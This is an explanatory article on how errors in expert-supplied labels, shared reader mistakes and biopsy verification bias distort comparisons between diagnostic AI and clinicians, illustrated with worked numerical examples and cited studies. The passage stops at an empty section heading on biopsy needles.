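# How to show that an AI diagnoses better than experts when experts supply the correct answers

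## What a reference standard is and the roles experts play in one

Diagnostic AI is software that takes medical data, most often an image such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and indicates whether the patient has a disease. Researchers test it by running it on data from a group of patients and comparing its answers with a second set of answers that they treat as correct. The method that produces this second set is the reference standard. It may be a biopsy or a record of what happened to the patients afterwards. Very often it is the opinion of one or more doctors who looked at the same images, which makes it hard to find out whether the software has become better than doctors.

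Suppose an AI flags a spot on a chest scan as cancer, but the radiologist saw nothing and labelled the scan clear. The researchers will count a false alarm against the AI whether the spot is the shadow of a rib or a tumour that the radiologist overlooked, because they can't tell the two apart from their data.

*Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters for one commercial product. The researchers took 100 chest X-rays from a hospital in Seoul, 50 from patients whose lung cancer pathologists had confirmed and 50 from people with a normal CT scan. Ten chest radiologists read the films, and the researchers built five versions of an expert label from their readings. The best version correctly labeled 72.6% of the cancers; eight of the 50 were not visible on the film. When the researchers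 scored the AI against each expert label instead of pathology, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared came out 10 to 18 percentage points too low, because cancers that the AI had found and the experts had missed counted as false alarms. Half of these patients had cancer, so the effect would be smaller in a screening clinic, where missed cancers make up a tiny part of the films that experts call clear.

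### The parts of a study and the two-by-two table

Much of the vocabulary for such studies comes from STARD, a reporting standard for diagnostic research. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends it to AI. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, uses the same terms in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

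The *target condition* is what the test should detect, which can be a disease, a stage of a disease, or any state that ought to prompt treatment. In the chest example it is lung cancer. The *index test* is the test under evaluation, here the AI. The *comparator* is the group of experts whose accuracy the researchers measure alongside the AI's. The *reference standard* is the method the researchers use to decide who has the target condition. An *expert label* is a reference standard in which one or more experts read the same material the AI sees.

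With these in hand, the scoring is simple. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer according to the reference standard, and an imaginary AI that flags 180 of them:

| | Reference standard: cancer | Reference standard: no cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 90 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 180 |
| AI clears | 10 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

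*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. A patient who has just received a result wants to know how far to believe it, which predictive values measure. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 90 of 180, or 50%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared people who do not have it, here 810 of 820, or 98.8%. Both values depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had cancer, the same AI would correctly flag nine of them but also flag 99 people without cancer, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 8%.

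Most AI systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the system flags a patient. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

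The AI's answer determines a patient's row in the table, and the reference standard determines the column. Every figure above depends on the columns. A comparator gets its own table, in which its answers determine the rows and each patient's column stays the same. In a worked example from the FDA, a test finds 44 of 51 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 86.3% with a margin of uncertainty from 74.3% to 93.2%. A bigger study would narrow that margin but would not correct a systematic error in the reference standard.

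### Three jobs for an expert

Experts can do three jobs in a study of this kind. They can label scans, recording the answers that will count as correct. They can serve as comparators, reading scans under test conditions so that researchers can compare their accuracy with the AI's. They can also sit on a panel that decides the correct diagnosis by vote or discussion, often with more information than the first readers had.

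In a study by Huh and colleagues, ten radiologists wrote the labels and ten others served as comparators, taking the reading test first alone and a month later with the AI's help. With pathology as the reference standard, the AI raised the comparators' specificity from 94.2% to 97.7%. With a majority vote of seven label writers as the standard, specificity went from 87.9% to 87.3%, so the real improvement did not show.

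*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, a July 2026 study of remote eye care, compared an AI with clinicians at judging whether a form of macular degeneration was active. The AI read cross-sectional scans of the retina, and its answers were compared with the decisions clinicians had made in routine care. Senior graders, who also had the patients' earlier scans and medical records, decided what was correct. They overturned the clinicians' decision in 12 cases where the AI had disagreed with it and in one where the AI had agreed. The clinicians were still more accurate, at 93.2% to the AI's 85.5%. But if their routine decisions had been used as the correct answers, those 12 cases would have counted as AI errors and the clinicians would have scored 100%.

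In the simplest case, a doctor who both sets the label and serves as the comparator agrees with the label every time, so the best an AI can do is tie. Having a group set the label reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose the label is the majority vote of three radiologists who are each right on 80% of scans and make mistakes independently. A fourth, equally accurate radiologist will agree with that label on about 74% of scans. Each of the three voters will agree with it on 84%, because a voter's answer stands unless both colleagues overrule it. An AI as accurate as these radiologists would therefore look ten points worse than each voter.

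A similar problem arises when a doctor who is being compared with the AI also sits on the panel, because that doctor then helps judge their own reading. If the panel sees the AI's output before deciding, its decision can be biased in the AI's favour, which is why the FDA advises against any comparison procedure that uses the new test's result.

Statisticians call this *incorporation bias*, which occurs when a test's result forms part of the standard used to judge that test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* attributes it largely to standards based on clinical judgement, because the clinician has often used the test to reach the diagnosis. The bias can also arise when the comparator is part of the standard. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of blood tests for infection in newborns, found that this was the case in 10 of 18 studies. The established test helped decide which babies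 were infected, which put the newer test at a disadvantage. An AI has the same disadvantage when it is compared with a doctor who helped write the labels.

The solution is to use different people for each job and keep them from seeing one another's answers. A 2026 guideline for orthopaedic research, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM-AI)*, calls for researchers to report this blinding separately for the people who set the reference standard and for the human readers compared with the AI.

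But blinding does not stop the AI and the experts from making the same mistake. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) explains this limit and examines 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In none of them did the AI's output enter the label, so there was no incorporation bias in the strict sense. But in 33 of the 44, the label was a human reading of the same image the AI had read. If the X-ray does not show a lesion, both will miss it, even with blinding. Only information the AI did not have, such as a different kind of scan or a tissue sample, can expose that error.

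### Why an expert label is not ground truth

AI researchers usually call their labels "ground truth". *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) traces the phrase to meteorology, where it means an observation made on the ground rather than by a remote sensor. A radiologist's label is more like the remote observation, because it comes from the same remote image that the AI reads. The checklist asks researchers to write "reference standard" instead, because a label may be uncertain and the word "truth" conceals that.

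*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Chen, Mermel and Liu, 2021) uses the regulator's definition of a reference standard, "the best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target ...". Which method counts as best depends on opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators. It can be a gold standard that everyone accepts or, if there is none, a proxy that closely tracks what happens to patients. The paper argues that a study whose labels are neither should report agreement with a comparative method instead of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

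The FDA gives the same advice and supplies the terms. The calculations stay the same, but sensitivity becomes "positive percent agreement" and specificity becomes "negative percent agreement". Two tests can agree closely and both be wrong. A new test will agree poorly with the old method whether it is better or worse, and the FDA says that no statistical technique can determine which it is from the agreement alone. A claim that AI outperforms experts has this problem when it rests only on expert labels.

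How far a good clinician's opinion can be from the truth depends on the disease, but there is seldom reason to assume that the gap is small. Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, cite studies in which clinicians disagreed about the same patient in 30 to 50% of cases, and the same clinician, asked twice, gave a different answer in 20 to 30%. In dentistry, Alkhattab and Bokhary found that one family of commercial AI products had a sensitivity of 92.3% in one study, where two people reading the same X-rays supplied the labels, and 47.9% in another, where specialists supplied them from three-dimensional scans without seeing the AI's answers. The first study covered only 20 X-rays and the two studies had different patients, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

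An expert label is adequate when the target condition is itself something visible in the image. For example, a careful expert reading of an X-ray is a fair standard for a dark area around a tooth root. The label becomes a problem when the paper's title claims detection of the disease rather than just the dark area.

### From a single reader to what happens to the patient

Abramoff and colleagues published a ranking of reference standards for AI that reads images of the eye, from Level IV, the least rigorous, to Level I. Abramoff disclosed financial interests in Digital Diagnostics, which makes such an AI and stands to gain if others are held to standards it has already met, but the order of the ranking is hard to dispute. The table shows the levels alongside what each kind of standard can and cannot establish. The ranking does not mention tissue samples, which matter far more in cancer than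 in eye disease.

| Standard | Level | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's reading | IV | Whether the AI reproduces that expert's answers | Who is right when the two differ |
| Several experts who read the same kind of image independently, then vote or confer | III | Whether the AI matches a view free of most individual slips | Whether disease exists that the image hides or that all of them misread |
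| An independent reading centre that publishes how consistent its graders are | II | Whether the AI matches trained graders on a repeatable scale | Whether the grade matters for the patient's future |
| Tissue under a microscope | Not ranked | Whether the sampled spot contains disease | What is present in places, or patients, that nobody sampled |
| The patient's outcome, or a grade with a proven link to outcome | I | Whether the finding foretold real harm | What would have happened without the treatment that followed |

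Experts still do the grading in the standards at the top of this table. In the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, a 2018 test of an AI for diabetic eye disease, three readers at an independent centre graded retinal photographs by majority vote, and readers there also checked cross-sectional scans for swelling. This standard is Level I because earlier long-running studies had established how often each grade on the scale leads to loss of sight. The ranking is still in use. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a study from December 2024, tested one AI against both a Level I and a Level II standard. *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms* (Domalpally, Chew and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of specialists voted to adopt an existing grading scale as the Level I standard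 for macular degeneration, partly because its grades predict who goes on to the late stage.

A grade with a proven link to outcome can even be a better standard than the outcome itself. Whether a diabetic patient goes blind depends on the laser treatment or injections a doctor orders after the diagnosis, and the AI has no part in those decisions. For some diseases, building a Level I standard would also be unethical. In retinopathy of prematurity, which threatens the sight of premature babies, it could mean leaving some treatable infants untreated to see what happened, so Abramoff and colleagues accept a Level II standard for that disease.

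Cost and convenience favor weaker reference standards. In October 2026, *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* described a test of an AI in an ordinary diabetes service. The reference standard was one ophthalmologist with more than fifteen years' experience, who graded the same photographs as the AI without seeing its answers. Although this was careful work, it is a Level IV standard. Such a study can show that the AI is a reasonable stand-in for this ophthalmologist when sorting patients for referral, but not that the AI is better.

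## Calculating what errors in expert labels do to the scores

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) point out in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that treating human labels as the truth means assuming from the start that people outperform any model trained on them. How much this assumption distorts the scores can be calculated from how common the disease is, how accurate the label and the AI are, and whether the two tend to be wrong about the same patients.

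Nobody running a real study knows all of these figures, but we can use plausible values to illustrate how a superior AI would score. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a prevalence of 10%, and that one expert labels all the patients with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Real standards can be about this accurate. Sherwin (2022) wrote *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* because researchers had tested a brain scan for one form of dementia against diagnostic criteria with a known sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 95%.

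### When the errors are independent

The expert labels 80 of the 100 people with cancer as having cancer and the other 20 as clear. Of the 900 people without cancer, the expert labels 855 as clear and 45 as having cancer. So 45 of the 125 cancer labels and 20 of the 875 clear labels are wrong.

A perfect AI tested on the same patients flags the 100 who have cancer and nobody else. It flags only 80 of the 125 patients the expert labeled as having cancer, so its apparent sensitivity is 64% and it appears to miss more than a third of the cancers. It clears 855 of the 875 patients the expert labeled clear, for an apparent specificity of 97.7%. It agrees with the expert on 935 of the 1,000 patients, or 93.5%.

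For comparison, a second expert, exactly as accurate as the first, also reads the scans. For now, assume the two make their errors independently, so a cancer that the first expert missed is no harder for the second than any other cancer. The second expert flags 80% of the 80 cancers with a correct label, or 64, and 5% of the 45 healthy people with a cancer label, or 2.25 on average. That is 66.25 of the 125 cancer labels, an apparent sensitivity of 53%. Among the 875 people labeled clear, the second expert clears 812.25 of the 855 who are healthy and 4 of the 20 with missed cancers. That is 816.25 of 875, an apparent specificity of 93.3%.

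The same steps work for any test. Write *p* for the prevalence, *S* and *C* for the sensitivity and specificity of the test, and *s* and *c* for those of the label. Then:

Apparent sensitivity = [*pSs* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *c*)] ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

Apparent specificity = [(1 − *p*)*Cc* + *p*(1 − *S*)(1 − *s*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*)*c* + *p*(1 − *s*)]

The first bracket in each formula counts the patients whose test result and label agree, whether both are right or both are wrong. The second bracket counts all patients with that label.

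Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, rearrange these formulas to show how far each score falls below its true value. The shortfall in sensitivity is the share of cancer labels that are wrong (here 45 of 125, or 36%) multiplied by Youden's index, *S* + *C* − 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The index is 1 for the AI and 0.75 for the second expert, so the AI loses 36 points of sensitivity and the expert loses 27. Because the better test loses more, the AI's true lead of 20 points shrinks to 11.

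The AI does keep its lead in Youden's index, though, because when errors are independent, the label shrinks every test's index by the same factor, 0.62 in this example. But the smaller lead takes a bigger study to detect, and the AI's score looks too poor for anyone to guess how good the AI is.

The prevalence of the disease determines which score the label errors distort more. If only 1% of the patients had cancer, the experts' false alarms would outnumber their correct cancer labels, and the perfect AI would show a sensitivity of 14% and a specificity of 99.8%. If half of them had cancer, it would show 94.1% and 82.6%. The second result fits what Huh and colleagues found with their chest X-rays, where half the patients had cancer and the AI's measured specificity was far too low. In a screening programme, where the disease is rare, sensitivity measured against expert labels is the less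 reliable score. Two hospitals could test the same AI against equally accurate experts and report different sensitivities only because the disease is more common in one of them.

### When two readers make the same mistakes

Sherwin's formulas assume that the test and the standard make errors independently, which Sherwin considers reasonable if the two work by different mechanisms. A brain scan and a list of clinical criteria might meet that condition, but two radiologists looking at the same film do not, and neither do a radiologist and an AI.

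Some patients are harder to diagnose than others. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the example of a parasite that technicians look for in stool samples under a microscope. A severe infection leaves more parasites to see, so the test works better on severe cases. If a second test also works better on severe cases, both will miss the same mild ones. In a chest X-ray, a small tumour behind a rib is the equivalent of a mild infection.

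The usual measure of this overlap is the covariance. Among people with cancer, it is the share whom both readers flag, minus the share they would both flag if their errors were independent. Two readers with 80% sensitivity would both flag 80% × 80% = 64% of the cancers if their errors were independent, and 80% if they flagged the same people. So the covariance can be at most 16 percentage points. If each reader clears 95% of healthy people, they would both clear 95% × 95% = 90.25% with independent errors and at most 95% otherwise, so the maximum there is 4.75 points. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) explains that the covariance reaches its maximum when a hidden yes-or-no feature of the patient, such as whether the tumour shows on the film at all, has a very strong effect on both tests.

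Now suppose that the second expert's errors overlap with the labeller's, with both covariances at half their maximum. The second expert is still right exactly as often as before, but the errors fall on different patients:

- Among the 100 people with cancer, both experts now flag 72 instead of 64. Of the 20 cancers that the labeller missed, the second expert misses 12 instead of 4.
- Among the 900 healthy people, the second expert repeats 23.6 of the labeller's 45 false alarms instead of 2.25. Both experts clear 833.6 people instead of 812.25.

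The second expert therefore flags 72 + 23.6 = 95.6 of the 125 cancer labels, an apparent sensitivity of 76.5%, and clears 833.6 + 12 = 845.6 of the 875 clear labels, or 96.6%. Overall, the second expert agrees with 94.1% of the labels and the perfect AI agrees with 93.5%, so the expert appears more accurate despite missing one cancer in five.

The overlap adds one term to the first bracket of each formula: *p* times the covariance among the ill plus (1 − *p*) times the covariance among the healthy. Subtil and colleagues observe that an imperfect label lowers the scores while shared errors raise them, so the net effect can go either way. Label errors hide an AI's superiority even when they are independent, and can reverse the ranking when they are shared.

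The perfect AI still has a higher measured specificity than the second expert, 97.7% to 96.6%. An excellent but imperfect AI, with a true sensitivity of 90%, a true specificity of 97%, and errors independent of the label, would have a measured sensitivity of 58.7% and a measured specificity of 95.0%. It would score below the second expert on every measure, even though its true sensitivity and specificity are both higher.

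The second expert scores higher than the perfect AI even before the overlap in errors reaches half the maximum. This happens at just under a quarter of the maximum for sensitivity and at about 45% for overall agreement. Huh and colleagues' study suggests that overlap of half the maximum is realistic. Their best expert label missed about 14 cancers. If every reader missed the eight that were not visible on the film, those eight alone would make up nearly 60% of the label's misses, which is the proportion that the second expert repeats in the example.

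Shared errors can also make a test look better than it is. In a constructed example, *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* compares a test with a standard that catches only half of all cases but never raises a false alarm. If their errors are independent, the test's apparent sensitivity equals its true sensitivity of 80%, because everyone the standard labels ill is ill. If their errors among the ill have a correlation of 0.4, its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, because the standard catches the easy cases and the test does well on those.

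Label errors bias a comparison most when one side shares more of them than the other. The simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* produced strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test's errors correlated strongly with those of the standard and the other's did not. If the AI and the second expert struggled with the same scans as the labeller, and to the same degree, much of the bias would cancel out. Researchers who have only expert labels cannot check this. Formulas can estimate true accuracy from apparent accuracy, but Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, found that they fail when the test and the standard share errors.

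### When the AI has learned the experts' mistakes

So far the second expert has shared the labeller's errors, but often the AI shares them instead. Developers train a diagnostic AI by adjusting it until its answers match the labels on a set of training scans. If the experts who labelled those scans, or others with the same habits, also label the test scans, the AI will score well for having learned those habits. Blinding does not prevent this, because the AI learns the habits during training.

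If an AI gives the same answer as the labeller on all but a random 5% of scans, its true sensitivity is 77%, because it flags 95% of the 80 cancers that the labeller caught and 5% of the 20 that the labeller missed. Its true specificity is 90.5%, so on both measures together it is worse than either expert. But its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and it has the highest overall agreement of any reader in the example.

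| Reader | True sensitivity and specificity | Apparent sensitivity and specificity | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 100%, 100% | 64%, 97.7% | 93.5% |
| Excellent AI, independent errors | 90%, 97% | 58.7%, 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Second expert, independent errors | 80%, 95% | 53%, 93.3% | 88.3% |
| Second expert, shared errors | 80%, 95% | 76.5%, 96.6% | 94.1% |
| AI that imitates the labeller | 77%, 90.5% | 95%, 95% | 95% |

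Even a worthless test can appear fairly accurate if it shares enough errors with the standard it is scored against. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a test that is right no more often than a coin toss and scored it against a standard that is right 70% of the time. The test made every error that the standard made. If half the cases are positive, the test's apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

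An example from dentistry shows how large the gap could be in practice. Alkhattab and Bokhary start from a study of human cadavers in which readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the inflammation visible under a microscope. They suppose that an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% when scored against such readings, and that it flags inflammation the readers miss no more often than it flags healthy tissue. The AI would find 90% of the 27% that readers see and 2% of the 73% that they miss, or about 26% of all the inflammation.

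This is a scenario, and Alkhattab and Bokhary do not offer it as a correction for any real product. An AI might find some of what readers overlook, and its true sensitivity would then be higher. But there is reason to worry, because in the study that scored commercial dental AI against three-dimensional scans, clinicians found 65.3% of affected teeth and the AI found 47.9%.

### Whether a model can surpass the experts who taught it

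A model trained on expert labels can be more accurate than the experts who supplied them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, built mathematical models of how individual clinicians combined the available cues into a diagnosis. Each model learned from the clinician's own judgements, not from the correct answers. The models were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and compared clinician and model on new ones.

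This happens because people are inconsistent. A clinician who is tired or distracted may judge the same case differently from one day to the next, while the model applies the clinician's usual policy every time. Suppose a clinician's judgements have a correlation of 0.4 with the truth and 0.8 with the model's predictions. If everything the model leaves out is noise, the model's correlation with the truth is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. But some of what it leaves out may be real skill, such as recognising a telling combination of signs that a simple formula cannot express. If it leaves out enough skill, the clinician will be more accurate than the model.

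*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that simple weighted sums predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does, whether the weights come from imitating a judge or are all equal. If equal weights are enough, the model's advantage can't come entirely from the expert's wisdom, which is a reason to think that much of it comes from consistency.

A model that learns from many people can also remove the errors on which they differ. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with chess models, each trained on online games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when they were made to pick the most probable move. The paper proves that a model that reproduces the players' moves in the same proportions as the players can do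 no better than the best of them. Always picking the most probable move amounts to a majority vote, which excludes a blunder that only a few players would make. The method failed for a model trained on players rated up to 1500, whose games were less diverse.

Training a diagnostic AI with a fixed cut-off on many experts' labels has a similar effect to taking a majority vote. Suppose two groups of experts, all with a sensitivity of 80%, each divide a large set of training scans among themselves. In the first group, each expert misses a random fifth of the cancers. Any given kind of cancer is then labelled correctly four times out of five, so a model that learns this and chooses the likelier answer will flag every cancer and be more sensitive than the experts. In the second group, all the experts detect the same 80% of cancers and miss the rest. Scans of the cancers they miss are always labelled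 cancer-free, so the model learns to miss them too and is no more sensitive than the experts.

Scoring these two models against expert labels on the test scans would then give the wrong result. The first model no longer makes its teachers' random mistakes, so it scores like the perfect AI in the table. The second makes exactly the mistakes in the labels, so it gets close to full marks.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* using invented facts, which let them control what each simulated expert knew. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model trained on their answers got more than 80% of questions right. The paper also describes two other ways for a model to outperform the experts who teach it. The model can learn each subject mainly from those who know it, which works if experts comment more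 often on what they understand. Labels might follow this pattern in a hospital where radiologists mostly read scans in their own specialty. The model can also combine pieces of knowledge that are spread across several experts.

The 20% result does not carry over to a yes-or-no diagnosis, which has only one wrong answer. The simulated experts had many wrong answers to choose from, so their errors scattered and the correct answer could win with few votes. If just 30% of experts recognise a certain subtle tumour, a model that follows the majority will miss that tumour every time. It would do worse on such cases than the best of the experts who labelled its training data. A lower cut-off can fix this. If experts flag 30% of these scans but only 5% of healthy ones, a model that has learned both rates can flag every scan that it predicts more than 15% of experts would flag. No cut-off helps with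 tumours that experts flag no more often than healthy scans.

*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) is the most direct medical test. It used chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. The researchers deliberately changed 5% to 25% of the labels on 1,000 training films. In some runs the errors went in both directions, and in others they were all false alarms or all misses. The researchers tested the models against the original labels. An ordinary neural network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.65 to 0.79, depending on the errors. A version penalised for giving different answers to flipped copies of the same film reached 0.75 to 0.84. The penalty makes it harder for a network to memorise wrong labels.

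The researchers conclude that the improved model outperformed biased readers in most cases, but that is hard to reconcile with these numbers when the readers make few errors. A reader who mislabels 5% of films at random has an area under the curve of about 0.95, well above the model's best. The experiment is better evidence that a model can tolerate bad labels than that it can surpass the people who wrote them. Its one-sided errors were also less troublesome than real bias, because the researchers chose at random which pneumonia films to mislabel as healthy, whereas a real reader tends to miss faint or awkwardly placed cases. They did not test a bias that all readers share, but they argue that the model would learn it faithfully and that correcting it would be "near impossible".

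In that case the labels set the limit, because the image may contain more than readers can see. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite work on lesions that three-dimensional scans had revealed but that were not visible on dental X-rays. Computed measures of the X-rays' texture still distinguished these lesions from healthy bone. An AI trained to reproduce human readings learns to ignore such a signal. To learn to use it, the AI needs labels from a source other than the X-ray.

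## Using biopsy as the standard

A biopsy can supply the correct answer without relying on an expert's reading of the scan. A doctor takes a small sample from the suspicious area, usually with a needle, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. This examination, called histology, shows individual cells and their arrangement, which neither a radiologist nor an AI can see on a scan. Pathologists make mistakes too, but their mistakes aren't concentrated in patients whose scans are hard to read.

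The gain can be large. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 patients had cancer, a radiologist labelled the scans, and a perfect AI had an apparent sensitivity of only 64%. Suppose instead that all 1,000 have a biopsy, and the pathologist recognises 96% of the cancers and mistakes 1% of the healthy samples for cancer. The pathologist then diagnoses 96 real cancers and nine false ones. Of those 105 patients, the AI flags only the 96 who have cancer, so its apparent sensitivity is 91%.

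Biopsy has four weaknesses as a standard. Only some patients get one, the needle can miss the tumour, pathologists disagree about what they see, and some of the cancers they correctly identify would never have harmed the patient.

### Who gets a biopsy

Doctors rarely biopsy people who seem healthy. In ordinary care, they rely heavily on the radiologist's reading to decide who has a biopsy, which is a problem if researchers then compare the AI with that same radiologist.

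In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with cancer, the radiologist flags 70 and the AI flags 80, with 65 in common. The radiologist catches five whom the AI misses, the AI catches 15 whom the radiologist misses, and both miss the other 15. The hospital biopsies only the patients whom the radiologist flagged, and the researchers treat everyone else as free of cancer.

| | In truth | In the study |
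|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 100 | 70 |
| Radiologist's sensitivity | 70% | 100% (70 of 70) |
| AI's sensitivity | 80% | 93% (65 of 70) |
| The 15 cancers that only the AI flagged | Correct detections | False alarms by the AI |
| The 15 cancers that both missed | Misses by both | Correct clearances by both |

The radiologist always scores 100% on finding cancers, because a cancer the radiologist misses is never biopsied and so is never counted. The AI can at best tie, just as if the radiologist had written the labels. The biopsies remove the radiologist's false alarms from the list of cancers, but they don't add the cancers the radiologist missed.

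This is verification bias. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the result of evaluating a test only on people whose disease status the best standard has confirmed. Excluding patients without a biopsy, instead of counting them as healthy, distorts the results in a different way. If the example also includes 900 people without cancer, and the radiologist and the AI each wrongly flag 90 of them, including 45 that both flag, then both have a true specificity of 90%. The biopsied group contains only people the radiologist flagged, 70 with cancer and 90 without. In that group, the radiologist's measured specificity is 0% and the AI's is 50%. The AI appears slightly less sensitive and far more specific than the radiologist, when it is really more sensitive and equally specific.

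A similar pattern appears in *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, which compared a licensed AI with routine radiology readings in 959 men who all went on to have a biopsy. Of these men, 86.5% had clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer of a grade likely to need treatment. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 20.9%, compared with 91.3% and 37.2% for the AI. Part of that difference may be real. But to the extent that the men were sent to biopsy because of the radiologists' readings, the radiologists would have shown higher sensitivity and lower specificity even if the AI were equally good.

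A 2025 study, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, tested a commercial AI on 252 men. The researchers assumed that men with a clear MRI and no biopsy had no cancer. The radiologists' area under the ROC curve was 0.95 and the AI's was 0.91. The assumption had some support, since a blood marker, adjusted for prostate size, was low in 90.4% of these men. Still, any cancer among them that only the AI spotted would have counted against the AI.

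Among men suspected of having prostate cancer, it is not rare for those with clear scans to have the disease. *Diagnostic performance of a fully automated AI algorithm for lesion detection* covers 272 men who had extensive biopsies of the whole prostate as well as the suspicious spots. The biopsies found significant cancer in 18% of the men whose scans human readers rated clear, and in 11% of those whose scans the AI rated clear. About half of the men in the study had significant cancer, so these rates would be lower in a healthier group.

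### Repairing the comparison

The most direct remedy is to biopsy every patient whom either reader flags. In the 1,000-patient example, that means 220 biopsies, which find 85 cancers. The radiologist flagged 70 of the 85, or 82%, and the AI flagged 80, or 94%. Both percentages are too high because they leave out the 15 cancers that both readers missed. But their ratio is correct, since the AI finds 1.14 times as many cancers as the radiologist whether the total is 85 or 100. The count of false alarms, 90 for each, is also correct. Together, the ratio and the false alarm counts are enough to support a claim that the AI is better. The method has two drawbacks. Researchers have to run the AI before the biopsies, which rules out most archives of old scans, and some patients must have a biopsy only because the AI flagged them.

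To estimate the sensitivities themselves, researchers have to look for cancer in the 780 people whom both readers cleared. They could biopsy a random tenth of them and multiply the number of cancers found by ten. With 15 cancers in the group, 78 biopsies will find one or two on average. They have about a one in five chance of finding none, which would leave the AI's estimated sensitivity at 94%. If they find three, the estimate drops to 70%. A usable estimate requires a much larger sample, and every biopsy is an invasive procedure on someone neither reader suspected of having cancer.

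Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that makes do with the biopsies doctors happened to order. The researcher sorts patients by their scan results, works out what share of the biopsied patients in each group had cancer, and applies that share to everyone else in the group. Suppose doctors had biopsied all the patients the radiologist flagged and some of the others:

| Who flagged the patient | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
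|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | 110 | 65 | 65 |
| Radiologist only | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| AI only | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Neither | 780 | 156 | 3 | 15 |

The biopsies found 78 cancers. The radiologist and the AI had each flagged 70 of them, so both appear to have a sensitivity of 90%. After the correction there are 100 cancers, and the sensitivities match their true values of 70% for the radiologist and 80% for the AI.

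The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan results, those who had a biopsy were just as likely to have cancer as those who did not. Statisticians call this "missing at random". But doctors don't choose patients for biopsy at random. If they had picked the 156 people in the last row because of worrying blood tests, they might have found nine cancers instead of three. The correction would then put 45 cancers in that group, lowering the AI's sensitivity to 62% and the radiologist's to 54%, but the ratio between the two would stay the same. Selection among the patients whom only the AI flagged would distort the comparison more, because it inflates only the AI's count. If the 20 biopsies in that row had found ten cancers, the AI would be credited with 95 detections instead of 80.

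Researchers can reduce the problem by also sorting patients by the recorded blood test result, or by whatever other recorded information guided the doctors. They should also make the correction separately for each hospital. In *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy*, the share of men with an MRI score of 4 out of 5 who had significant cancer ranged from 23% to 68% between centres.

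The correction doesn't work in the original example because nobody the radiologist cleared had a biopsy, so there is no share to apply. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 48 methods for correcting verification bias, including some for data that are not missing at random, but also found that clinical researchers made limited use of them. Researchers more often check the remaining patients against a different standard, often a few years of follow-up. This is called *differential verification*, and it introduces its own bias if the second standard misses cancers that a biopsy would have caught.

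### Whether the needle hits the lesion

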